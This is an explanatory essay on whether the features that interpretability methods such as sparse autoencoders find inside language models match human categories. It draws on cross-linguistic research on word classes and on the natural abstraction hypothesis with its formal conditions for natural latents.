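# Should interpretability expect a model's internal concepts to match human categories?

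## Features, labels and what a match would mean

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network, while other kinds of testing look only at its output. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, and training produces billions of numbers with no annotations. Much of interpretability therefore involves splitting a network's internal activity into parts and giving each part a name in ordinary language, such as "coffee", "regret" or "citations in scientific papers".

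Some parts are hard to name because a researcher who reads the texts that activate them finds no pattern that a word or short phrase would describe. The researcher may have missed the pattern, the network may have been split into the wrong parts, or the network may have a category that people lack. Which explanation is most likely depends partly on how closely one should expect a network's categories to follow human ones, and researchers disagree about that.

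### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 entries, so one can picture it as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

The obvious unit of analysis is the single neuron, which computes one number. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the ideal case as a neuron whose activation is large on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. Changing that activation shifts the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons instead respond strongly to several things that a person would consider unrelated, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

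The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which each take part in many features, is superposition. A space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. Barez and colleagues still consider this a hypothesis about large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough dimensions for all its features.

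If neurons are poor units, directions may be better ones. On this view an activation arrow $h$ is approximately a sum of fixed directions $v_i$, each with a strength $\alpha_i$ that varies with the text:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

The evidence better supports the weak version of the idea, that some concepts in the model have such a direction, than the strong version, that every concept does. Researchers have found representations that a single direction does not describe well.

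*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several objects called "features", including neurons, directions and the nodes of a circuit. Here a feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity, usually a direction, that some method proposes as one unit of what the model represents. The word "proposes" matters because a more generous definition can settle in advance whether a model's concepts match human categories. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues for using sparse autoencoders to find unknown concepts. In practice it defines a concept by its description in natural language, which excludes any concept that nobody can describe. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and allow that it may have no natural human description.

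### Extracting a feature and testing it

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. They first run the model on a large body of text and record the activations at one place, for example between two layers. For each recorded arrow $h$, the first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes one number per dictionary entry:

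$$z = \sigma(Wh + c)$$

Here $W$ and $c$ are numbers that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a function that helps to set most entries of $z$ to zero. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions of the entries that remain:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i v_i$$

Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity small, on average over all the recorded activations:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

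The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises activity in the dictionary, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Researchers usually fix the length of each $v_i$ at one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening the $v_i$ to compensate. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest $z_i$ for each token.

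Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature, and it "fires" on a token when its $z_i$ is above zero. Nothing in the formula refers to words, meanings or people. Training rewards faithful and sparse reconstruction, so whether the features correspond to anything with a name has to be tested empirically. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary.

To train a probe, the researcher instead starts with a category, such as nouns, gathers activations for tokens that people have already sorted, and trains a simple classifier to predict the category from the activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the category, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may ignore that information, or the probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the category, as word frequency does with part of speech. A standard precaution is to train a second probe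 on randomly assigned labels and see how much better the real one does. Because a probe can test only for categories that researchers have chosen, features without names come mainly from methods like the SAE.

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers change the model's internal activity and check whether the output changes as predicted. They can set the feature to zero by subtracting $z_i v_i$ from the activations and letting the rest of the computation run. They can also multiply the feature to turn it up or down, which is called steering, or replace its value with the one it has on a different text. A change in the output is evidence that the model uses the feature, but no change is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may hold the same information in a second place.

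### How a feature gets its label

People can label features by reading the texts that activate them, but there are soon too many features to label by hand. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined ready-made SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. With 32,768 features per layer, these SAEs have over a million features in total. In practice, another language model writes the labels. It receives texts that activate the feature strongly, often with texts that do not, and names what the strongly activating texts share. To score the label, a language model uses it to predict where the feature will activate in other texts, and the score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations.

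A high score is weaker evidence for a label than it looks. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. They sampled 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. On new sentences chosen to test each label, the neuron fired in 64% of the cases that the label covered, and the label covered 50% of the cases in which the neuron fired. Each original score was based on ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and carries the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Five random texts will hardly ever contain "2001", so the label can get a perfect score despite the mistake. Neurons are hard to label for the reasons given above, and labelling models have improved since, but the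 weakness in the sampling does not depend on either.

Labels of this kind also describe when a feature fires and leave out what it does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, separate the two by studying both the SAE's encoder, which determines what switches a feature on, and its decoder, which determines what the feature then adds to the activations. In two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, about a quarter of the features pushed the output towards a coherent cluster of related tokens, by thresholds that Liu and Deng set themselves. Other features act on attention, which carries information between token positions. Removing features that specialise in directing attention changed the attention pattern far more than removing comparable features did, with median ratios of at least 43. Such a feature can have a precise function without corresponding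 to any recognisable word, so a labeller who looks for a topic will either find none or assign one that isn't there.

People who check labels bring their own bias. In 2017 OpenAI reported a single neuron whose activity followed the sentiment of a text, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) prefer to give it a new word, because the familiar one encourages readers to assume that the neuron's activity matches their own idea of sentiment in cases nobody has examined.

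### What counts as a match

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) complains that machine-learning researchers are vague about what it means for a network to represent a human concept. The vagueness arises partly because "match" has three senses.

A feature and a category cover the same cases if the feature fires on every instance of the category and on nothing else. Huang and colleagues tested labels against this standard. It is strict, and whether a feature meets it depends on the texts or pictures used. Freiesleben gives the example of a picture collection in which the basketballs are the only orange objects. Testing a feature on those pictures cannot show whether it detects basketballs or the color orange.

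A feature and a category may overlap only partly. A common measure of overlap divides the number of cases they share by the number that belong to either. The threshold for calling this a match is a convention. Network dissection, a 2017 method for finding concepts in image classifiers, accepted a score of 0.04, and Freiesleben points out that even its best published examples reached only about 0.3.

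A match could also mean that the feature plays the same role as the category in producing output. Huang and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron encodes the year, replacing its value with the one from a prompt about another year should change the answer accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons played the roles their labels implied, although the labels overlapped substantially with the cases in which the neurons were active. Freiesleben holds that part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's effect on the prediction.

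One feature from Ronge and colleagues overlaps with the category of coffee but seems to play a different role in the model. Its automatic label is "references to coffee", but it fires on "coffin" as well as on coffee. Suppose a text mentions coffee ten times and coffins ten times, and the feature fires on all twenty mentions. Its overlap with the category of coffee is then ten out of twenty, or 0.5, more than ten times the threshold that network dissection used. If the text mentioned coffee but not coffins, the overlap would be perfect, and the feature and the category would cover the same cases. To test the feature's role, Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, which it continued with "coffin". When they strongly suppressed the feature, the model continued with "casket", which still refers to a burial but doesn't begin with "coff".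 This suggests that the feature plays the role of a string of letters.

### Verdicts on a feature without a name

An unmatched feature is one for which nobody has found an adequate label. Three verdicts are possible.

The verdict of failure means that a human category would fit, but either the label or the model fell short of it. Ronge and colleagues describe a feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" that doesn't fire on the word "coffee" alone but does fire after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink is poison. "Whatever somebody is drinking" would suit these examples better, and if that description held up on more text, the feature would only have needed a better label. Until someone corrects a bad label, a monitor that relies on it will raise alarms in the wrong places. In other cases, the model has learned the category badly. An image classifier may learn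 to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so that it uses a feature that fires on snow to identify wolves. This is a finding about the model, because it predicts errors on images of wolves without snow or huskies in snow.

A feature is an artifact if the extraction method produced it and the model does not use it as a unit. An SAE is a separate network trained to imitate the model's activations, and Barez and colleagues warn that such an imitation may contain features that do not exist in the original. SAEs trained on the same activations can also yield partly different dictionaries. An artifact supports no conclusion about the model's concepts, even if the texts that activate it seem to suggest one.

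A model's concept is non-human if people have no word or ready combination of words for it. The combination must be "ready" because a long enough description might capture almost anything. Hewitt and colleagues concede this to critics who think existing vocabulary is enough, but reply that a paragraph is no substitute for a word. They assume, without trying to prove it, that humans and machines divide up the world differently. If non-human concepts are common, a person who interprets a model using only familiar labels will miss part of what drives its output and will have to learn new categories to see it.

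A badly learned category can be hard to distinguish from a non-human one. Freiesleben mentions that classifiers can recognise sweaters by their typical textures, which people do not use. The texture substitutes for the human category, as the snow behind the wolf does, but unlike the snow it keeps working in new pictures, so it looks more like a concept than a mistake.

The verdicts also depend on one another, so they should be tested in order. Artifact comes first, because the other two verdicts assume that the feature belongs to the model. Failure comes second, because a claim that no human category fits is only as reliable as the search for one. Non-human concept comes last, and it needs positive evidence that the model uses the category, since labellers giving up is not enough. The amount of evidence needed depends on how common such concepts are likely to be, so their likely frequency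 should be estimated before any of the tests.

### Whose categories

Any such comparison requires a stock of human categories. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. This definition is broad, and what it covers changes over time. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago, and people of 100,000 years ago probably had hunting concepts that nobody now understands. The definition also covers specialist concepts, such as forks and pins in chess, which a non-player would need to have explained. The best coffee feature that Ronge and colleagues found worked in English, German and Japanese but did not respond to "portafilter" or "ristretto". Whether that omission counts against the feature's label depends on whether the standard is a barista's idea of coffee terms or a casual drinker's.

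Under a stricter standard, a feature would match only if it corresponded to a category that most people share, so more features would count as unmatched without any change in the model. Differences between languages complicate the choice further. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warm and sociable cosiness, and the Korean *jeong*, an affection that grows only with time. A labeller who writes only in English might be unable to label a feature that tracked *gezelligheid*, though a Dutch speaker could name it in one word.

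## How far word classes differ between languages

The lack of an English word for *gezelligheid* is a small difference between languages, because an English speaker can learn the concept and borrow the word. A difference in word classes, the sets of words that behave alike in a grammar, would be more fundamental, because most grammatical rules refer to classes such as noun and verb. A model feature that cut across nouns and verbs would look foreign to everyone if all human languages had the same classes, but otherwise it might look foreign only to people who learned their grammar from English.

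Most linguists reject the school definitions, in which nouns name things, verbs name actions and adjectives name properties, since "arrival" and "forgiveness" are English nouns and neither names an object. The standard alternative, which Mansfield reviews in *Word classes*, puts words in one class if they fit the same grammatical slots. "Cat" and "arrival" both fit after "the", and "walk" accepts the ending "-ed". But other languages have different articles and endings, or none, so the method leaves open whether two languages have the same classes, and even whether some language has only one.

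### Sentences without obvious nouns or verbs

The best-known candidates for languages with a single word class are Nuu-chah-nulth (Nootka in older works) and the Salish languages, all from the Pacific Northwest, and Tagalog, from the Philippines. Evans and Osada (2005), in *Mundari*, present the classic examples side by side, in pairs where the words for "work" and "man" swap positions.

| Language | Sentence | Word for word | Translation |
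|---|---|---|---|
| Nuu-chah-nulth | *mamu:k=ma qu:ʔas-ʔi* | working-PRESENT man-the | The man is working. |
| | *qu:ʔas=ma mamu:k-ʔi* | man-PRESENT working-the | The working one is a man. |
| Straits Salish | *čəy cə swəy'qə'* | work the man | The man works. |
| | *swəy'qə' cə čəy* | man the work | The working one is a man. |
| Tagalog | *nagtatrabaho ang lalaki* | working TOPIC man | The man is working. |
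| | *lalaki ang nagtatrabaho* | man TOPIC working | The one who is working is a man. |

The first word in each sentence is the predicate, which states something, and the other is the argument, which identifies whom the statement is about. English speakers have to add "is a" to make "man" a predicate, and build a phrase like "the one who is working" to make "work" an argument that refers to a person. In these sentences either word can fill either position, and the difference in meaning comes only from their positions.

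Predicate calculus, a language logicians invented, works this way throughout. "x runs", "x is big" and "x is a man" all have the same form: RUN(x), BIG(x), MAN(x). Jelinek analysed Straits Salish similarly in 1995. On that analysis, every full word, including names, means "be such-and-such", so the sentence for "Eloise was born" literally means that the one who is Eloise exists.

In Nuu-chah-nulth, the counter-evidence appears when speakers leave out the ending *-ʔi*, "the", as Jacobsen pointed out in 1979. They can say *mamu:k=ma qu:ʔas*, "a man is working", but not *qu:ʔas=ma mamu:k* for "a working one is a man". Of the two words, only "man" can be an argument without a determiner, so the language does have a class that resembles nouns, although the difference disappears when a speaker adds "the".

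In Tagalog, the difference appears when one word modifies another. Haspelmath (2023), in *Word-class universals and language-particular analysis*, compares "father's house", "small house" and "the woman who is reading". The word for "father" takes the marker *nang*, while "small" and "reading" take a different marker, *na* or *-ng*. So speakers treat a word for a person differently from words for a property and an action, even though all three can follow *ang*.

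In *Going Radical in Salish*, Davis (2024) calls the claim that Salish languages have no word classes a "Zombie Hypothesis" because it keeps returning after linguists have refuted it. He also argues against a newer version, that roots have no class until a speaker builds them into a sentence. If that were right, plural marking could apply to the bare root, before any marking that only verbs have. In Halkomelem, a Salish language, verbs have a form for ongoing events that nouns and adjectives lack. To say that several things are cracking, speakers make the ongoing form of "crack" plural, so the plural applies to something that is already a verb. Diminutives follow the same pattern, since Halkomelem verbs have them only in the ongoing form.

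Haspelmath cites Lillooet, another Salish language in Davis's paper, as an example of a language in which "woman", "smart" and "arrive" are all predicates without any linking word. This is compatible with Davis's description because Lillooet speakers treat these words alike in that construction but distinguish between them in others. Whether the language "has nouns" therefore depends on which constructions a linguist examines.

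### Mundari under four tests

Mundari, spoken by about three quarters of a million people in northern India, had a similar reputation for a century. In his 1903 grammar, the missionary John Hoffmann wrote that a Mundari word belongs to no part of speech by itself and is "simply a vague elastic word". *Buru* means "mountain" as an argument, but "heap up" with verb endings. *Jom* means "eat" as a predicate and "food" as an argument.

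Linguists were still repeating Hoffmann's claim in the 2000s, relying mostly on the 1903 grammar. Evans and Osada re-examined it using Osada's fieldwork, Maki Purti's judgements as a native speaker, and the sixteen-volume encyclopaedia that Hoffmann compiled later. They proposed tests that a language should pass before anyone concludes it has no noun-verb distinction.

One test, equivalent distribution, requires that words from the two supposed classes can occur in all the same places. Mundari has a linking word, *tan*, that works like "are" in "those men are headmen". Speakers cannot combine it with *hijuq*, "come".

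Another test concerns meaning. When a word moves to a new position, its new meaning must follow from the old one plus whatever the position contributes, and comparable words must change in the same way. Evans and Osada call this compositionality. The "work" and "man" sentences pass, which is why they became famous. Some Mundari words come close, such as "teacher", which means "work as a teacher" when it is a predicate. But *hoRo*, "person" or "Munda", means "speak Munda". (The capital letter stands for a consonant made with the tongue curled back.)

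Mundari words for tools are just as unpredictable when used as verbs. "Scissors" becomes "cut with scissors", while "knife" becomes "forge into a knife". English is irregular in the same way. To shovel coal is to use a shovel on it, but to cup one's hands is to shape them like a cup, and to can fruit is to put it in cans. Evans and Osada conclude that Mundari speakers, like English speakers, often turn a noun into a verb without adding anything to it, which linguists call zero conversion, and have to learn the new meaning separately.

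Bidirectionality requires that verbs can serve as arguments, as well as nouns as predicates. Writers who claim that a language is flexible tend to focus on nouns as predicates and pay less attention to verbs as arguments. In Mundari, the bare verb *om*, "give", cannot be the subject of "the one who gave died". Speakers have to add markers that turn it into a small clause. Evans and Osada say that the vast majority of verbs need such markers, which seems to conflict with their own word list, where 27 of 41 verbs, including "give", have some use as a noun. Even so, bare "give" cannot mean "the one who gave", whereas the Salish word for "work" needs only a determiner to mean "the one who works".

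The last test is exhaustiveness, which means that a claim about a word class has to hold for the whole vocabulary. Otherwise a few well-chosen examples can make almost any language look flexible. In Mundari, the word for "mother" can be used as a verb, but the word for "father" cannot. "Tiger" can be a verb meaning "turn into a tiger", but "dog", "cat" and "goat" can't be verbs. Most plant names are only nouns, though "tamarind" can also mean "be sour".

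To measure how far this flexibility extends, Evans and Osada then chose 105 words covering many kinds of meaning. They found that 74 (70%) could be both noun and verb. Among the 64 basic nouns, 47 (73%) could be predicates, compared with 65% of their English equivalents. The list was biased towards flexible words because it included earlier writers' best examples. For a fairer estimate, Osada took every entry from randomly chosen pages of Hoffmann's encyclopaedia.

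| Possible uses | Number of words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Noun only | 772 | 20% |
| Verb only | 1,099 | 29% |
| Both | 1,953 | 51% |
| Total | 3,824 | 100% |

These figures rely mainly on Hoffmann's entries, which Osada checked with one speaker. Even a very thorough dictionary may omit some uses, so the true share of flexible words could be higher than 51%. It would have to be much higher to undermine the conclusion, because the share should be 100% in a language without the distinction. The comparison with English is less certain, because Evans and Osada made it only for the short list.

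### The defence of flexible languages

The article appeared with three replies, by Peterson, Hengeveld and colleagues (2005), in *Commentary*. One was "Mundari as a flexible language", by Kees Hengeveld and Jan Rijkhoff. According to Evans and Osada (2005), who answer them in *Mundari and argumentation in word-class analysis*, Hengeveld and Rijkhoff argue that a word in a flexible language has one vague meaning and that its position in the sentence brings out the relevant part. The Samoan word *lā*, for instance, covers "sun", "be sunny" and "sunny". On this view, irregular changes of meaning prove little, because metaphor is part of ordinary language and a heap of firewood does resemble a mountain.

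Hengeveld and Rijkhoff had a further reason to want a flexible type, because a classification that helps to explain word order is more than a convenience. *Parts-of-speech systems and word order* (Hengeveld, Rijkhoff and Siewierska 2004) had argued that a language's word classes partly determine its word order. If a language has words that specialise in modifying nouns, listeners can recognise a modifier from the word itself, so speakers can order their words relatively freely.

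Evans and Osada reply that anyone who claims a word has a vague meaning should be able to state that meaning. The English word "cousin", for example, is vague about sex, but it can be defined as "child of a parent's sibling", which covers both cases. Hengeveld and Rijkhoff offered no such definition for any Mundari word. Evans and Osada also tested *jom* with a verb meaning "finish", which can combine with either a thing or an activity. If *jom* were vague between food and eating, the sentence could mean either "they have finished the food" or "they have finished eating". It has only the first meaning, and speakers use a doubled form, *jojom*, for the activity. This is good evidence against vagueness, though it concerns a single word.

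Mansfield objects to two of the tests. People catch a ball and catch a flight, but nobody concludes from the difference in meaning that "catch" belongs to two word classes, which weakens the argument from irregular meanings. Mansfield also objects that if one exception is enough to establish a separate class, classes become very easy to establish. This would matter more for a language with a handful of exceptions than for Mundari, where 49% of the large sample had only one use. The dispute has continued, and Leufkens (2011) still described Kharia, a related language, as apparently having no word classes of this kind.

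### Adjectives, plurals and tenses

Adjectives vary more than nouns and verbs do. R. M. W. Dixon compared diverse languages in 1977 and found that many have only about 10 to 20 adjectives, mostly for age, size, value and colour. He later co-edited a volume that argued that every language has a class of adjectives, though not necessarily a large one. Some contributors disagreed, including Nick Enfield, who treats Lao adjectives as a kind of verb. In Martuthunira, an Australian language, adjectives are hard to tell from nouns.

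In Cantonese, for example, adjectives behave like verbs. Both "he's not young" and "he's not crying" put "not" directly before the adjective or verb, while "he's not a student" also needs a word for "be". In Mohawk, words for properties resemble verbs but differ from them in some ways. Mark Baker, who believes that word classes are universal, called it an "unanswerable question" whether these differences justify a separate class or only a subtype of verb.

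Linguists may even have a choice about which division between words to treat as the main one. In Godoberi, a language of the Caucasus, about a third of verbs and adjectives begin with a gender marker. Only verbs mark tense, so the two features divide these words into four groups. A grammarian could treat gender marking as the main division and tense as the minor one, and Haspelmath thinks linguists do the opposite mostly out of tradition.

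Some grammatical categories are missing from whole languages. European languages usually require a plural form for nouns, East Asian languages often make it optional, and many languages have no plural marking. Mandarin marks aspect, such as whether an event is complete, but not tense, and a few languages seem to mark neither. People who speak a language without plurals can still say that there were several dogs, but their grammar doesn't require them to indicate this each time they mention dogs.

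### Chamorro and the case for universal classes

Baker and other linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky hold that every language has nouns, verbs and adjectives, as part of an innate blueprint for grammar. Baker argued in 2003 that words with two uses count against this view only if the ambiguity extends to an entire open class, one that readily accepts new words. Neither Mundari nor English is an exception by that standard. The history of the debate also supports this view, since linguists have repeatedly claimed that a language lacks the noun-verb distinction and closer study has usually found it.

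Sandra Chung made the case in detail for Chamorro, an Austronesian language of the Mariana Islands. An earlier grammar by Topping and Dungca (1973) had replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives with two classes that covered nearly all content words. Class I words can take a passive prefix, *ma-*, and Class II words can form a predicate with the subject pronoun *yo'*, "I". "See" is therefore in Class I, while "go", "big" and "person" are all in Class II.

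In *Are lexical categories universal?*, Chung (2012) argues that Chamorro has nouns, verbs and adjectives. Speakers turn nouns into verbs and adjectives without any audible marker, which makes words seem to move freely between functions. The meanings change in much the same way as when English speakers turn a noun into a verb. Chung concludes that the three classes are universal and that the main ways of forming them may be too.

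Haspelmath (2012), in *Escaping ethnocentrism in the study of word-class universals*, accepts Chung's facts but disputes what they establish. He sorts Chamorro words into four kinds, represented by "see", "go", "big" and "person", and lists the grammatical properties of each. Three properties separate "see" words from the other kinds, and three separate "person" words from the others. Only one separates "see" and "go" words from "big" and "person" words, and Chung's class of verbs depends on it. There are six ways to merge the four kinds into two or three classes, and Haspelmath finds none clearly best. Stassen, in *Predicative Adjectives*, a chapter of a world atlas of language structures, records that Chamorro adjectives behave like verbs when they are predicates, which supports yet another grouping.

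Haspelmath adds that a linguist who looks for English categories in Chamorro will probably find evidence for them, but one could also describe English with the four Chamorro classes, since English transitive and intransitive verbs differ in several ways. Chung's result therefore doesn't show that the English set is universal. Chung (2023), in *A Brief Guide to Comparing Topping and Dungca's (1973) Chamorro reference grammar*, notes that her grammar and the older one differ little in the language data they describe. She thinks the authors' theoretical training is the more likely reason their analyses diverge.

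A feature that seems to match no human category may match a word class in an unfamiliar language. Suppose a feature fired on words like "go", "big" and "person" but not on words like "see". Someone who thinks in English parts of speech would have no name for it, but it already has one, Class II, in a published grammar of a human language.

*Theoretical Linguistics* (2012) also published a reply to Chung by William Croft and Eva van Lier, "Language universals without universal categories". Croft accepts that each language has well-defined word classes but denies that these classes are the same in every language. In his earlier reply to Evans and Osada, he accused linguists of "methodological opportunism", meaning that they choose the tests that yield the classes they expect. Applying every possible test would split even English adjectives into smaller classes. For example, "awake" normally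 comes after a verb, as in "the children are awake", while "entire" comes only before a noun.

Evans and Osada answer that the choice of tests is less arbitrary than Croft suggests, because the same few tests work in language after language: definiteness for nouns, tense and aspect for verbs, and comparison for adjectives. Some tests also predict the results of others. This doesn't establish a fixed universal list of classes, but the regularity still needs explaining.

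### Where the regularity lies

Croft locates what word classes share across languages in prototypes, which pair a kind of meaning with the job that words of that kind usually do. Haspelmath turns this idea into a grid. The rows are roots (minimal forms such as "dog" or "run"), sorted by whether they denote objects, properties or actions. The columns are the jobs of reference (picking something out), modification (narrowing it down) and predication (stating something about it). The rows and columns are comparative concepts, which linguists define to compare languages. In the English examples below, the extra marker is in italics.

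| | Reference | Modification | Predication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | no extra marker | the rent *of* the house | *is* a student |
| Properties | the new *one* | no extra marker | *is* big |
| Actions | the open*ing* | the work *that* they did | no extra marker |

Haspelmath takes three universals from Croft's work:

- If a language has a copula, a form like "is" that signals predication, speakers use it with object roots, property roots or both.
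- If a language has a special marker for modification, speakers use it with action roots, object roots or both.
- If a language has a special marker for reference, speakers use it with property roots, action roots or both.

The wording is loose because many languages leave other cells of the grid unmarked too. Russians say the equivalent of "Misha student", and Spanish speakers say *la nueva*, "the new", for "the new one". A marker can also spread to the whole column, like Mandarin *de*, which appears in "father's house", "beautiful house" and "laughing children". The universals exclude the reverse of the English pattern. No known language requires a copula for "Penny runs" but not for "Penny student" and "Penny big". Haspelmath knows of no language that requires a copula with action roots.

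He explains this by frequency. People mostly use object words to refer, property words to modify and action words to predicate. Listeners expect these pairings, so speakers can leave out the marker there and use it for less expected ones. The account assumes only that people everywhere talk about objects and events in broadly similar ways and avoid wasted effort, so it doesn't require inborn word classes.

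A related pattern may explain why adjectives are so hard to classify. English uses its copula, "be", with both object words and property words, Cantonese uses its copula only with object words, and some languages have no copula. Linguists have found no language that uses a copula with property words but not with object words. Markers that identify the subject, like the Latin verb endings for "I" and "you", follow a similar order. Latin attaches them only to action words; Maricopa, a language of the American Southwest, attaches them to action and property words; and Turkish attaches them to all three. In both patterns, property words fall between object words and action words, so a language can group them with either.

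The grid identifies the typical members of each word class but not the class's boundaries. Evans and Osada expect any language with adjectives to include "big" and "good" among them, but "intelligent" may be an adjective in one language and not in another. Languages also differ in how far their nouns extend beyond words for objects. In an informal comparison of stories in English and Murrinhpatha, an Australian language, Mansfield found that the English nouns were mostly abstract, like "vote" and "chance", while the Murrinhpatha nouns were mostly concrete, like "tree" and "person".

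Languages can differ in what the basic form of a verb means. Davis lists fifty Lillooet roots with meanings like "get cut", "get washed" and "get boiled", and speakers add a suffix to mention the person who does the cutting or washing.

On this evidence, a feature that responds to object words when they are used to refer to something has a counterpart in the grammar of every language that follows Haspelmath's universals. The feature's exact boundary has no single counterpart, because languages differ on whether the category includes words like "explosion" or "intelligent".

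## The natural abstractions argument and its critics

Haspelmath attributes the shared part of word classes to something outside grammar, the similar ways in which people everywhere talk about objects and events. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, makes a much broader claim of the same kind. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world leads many different learners, including people and neural networks, to the same concepts. If he is right, features with human names should be common, and even features without them should usually stand for something people could learn to recognise.

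An abstraction, in this sense, is a summary of a system that leaves out most of the detail and keeps what helps predict other things. A steel gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but to predict what the rest of the machine will do, an engineer needs little more than the gear's angle and speed. A natural abstraction is a summary that many different learners would arrive at because of how the world is structured.

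### The claims inside the hypothesis

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, separates three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains the information that matters far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.

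Abstractability is the least controversial, because much of science consists of finding such summaries. A reader's comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes a later simulation of randomly linked variables. Two distant regions had 110 variables each, but three to ten dimensions were enough to capture how they were related. The result supports abstractability but has no bearing on human-compatibility, since people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

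In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) divide convergence into several claims. One is that most learners draw on the same fairly small stock of abstractions, though each may use a different part of it. Another is that the stock is roughly discrete. For example, it includes a gear's speed and its temperature, but not an arbitrary mixture such as 0.7 times the speed plus 0.3 times the temperature. Two more are that general-purpose learners can acquire any abstraction in the stock once they encounter what it describes, and that people and machine-learning models both draw on it.

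The hypothesis allows for natural abstractions that people don't already use. A network could have one that no human language has a word for. But the hypothesis does predict that people could learn the concept, unless it is too complex for a human brain.

The argument for convergence starts from the fact that no learner has enough memory to track every atom, so each has to leave out almost everything. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The movement of each hair on the cat makes no difference that the mouse could predict, because noise soon swamps such small effects. The cat's position and direction do make a difference, and they would also matter to a bird or a robot vacuum. Learners with different goals therefore have reason to keep track of the same few quantities.

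Wentworth also argues from the way people learn words. An image of one megabyte consists of eight million bits, so there are $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible images and $2^{2^{8{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to sort them into those that show a dog and those that don't. Someone learning the right way from labelled examples alone would need about $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ of them, but people usually need between one and five. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, conclude that people must have a short list of candidate categories before they hear the word "dog", and that different people must have much the same list.

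This is good evidence that people share concepts, but they also have similar brains, senses and upbringings. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore treat similarities between human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general.

### Two conditions for a natural latent

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have made part of the hypothesis precise. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the temperature of a gas in a model of its molecules. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two observed parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a latent $\Lambda$ that satisfies two conditions. The first is mediation:

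$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

For someone who knows $\Lambda$, seeing $X_1$ is no further help in predicting $X_2$. Everything that connects the two parts goes through $\Lambda$. The other condition is redundancy:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The formula means that someone who sees either part alone can work out $\Lambda$ with certainty. Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell allow a small error $\varepsilon$ in each condition.

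A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any chunk of the gas is enough to measure it, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those in a distant chunk.

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. $X_1$ is a mediator, because someone who already knows all of $X_1$ can learn nothing more from it about the other part. A constant, such as the number 7, is redundant, because it can be known without seeing either part. Mediation requires $\Lambda$ to include all the information that the two parts share, and redundancy requires it to include nothing else.

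A natural latent is defined relative to a probability distribution over parts of the world, while an SAE feature is a direction in one network's activations. A network could contain all the information in a natural latent without representing it as a single direction.

### A coin flipped in two batches

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches, where the bias is the chance of heads. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because for someone who knows it, one batch is no help in predicting the other. Redundancy depends on the size of the batches. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the share of heads in a batch and the true bias, is

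$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

for a bias $p$ and a batch of $n$ flips. Near a bias of one half it is about 0.016 for 1,000 flips and 0.16 for 10. A batch of 1,000 flips of a fair coin will therefore usually contain between 47% and 53% heads, and either batch gives a good estimate of the bias. A batch of ten can easily contain three heads or seven, so two such batches often suggest quite different coins, and redundancy fails.

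Three single flips have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell reason that such a latent would have to be deducible from the first flip, so it could contain no more than that flip's result. But the other two flips don't reveal that result.

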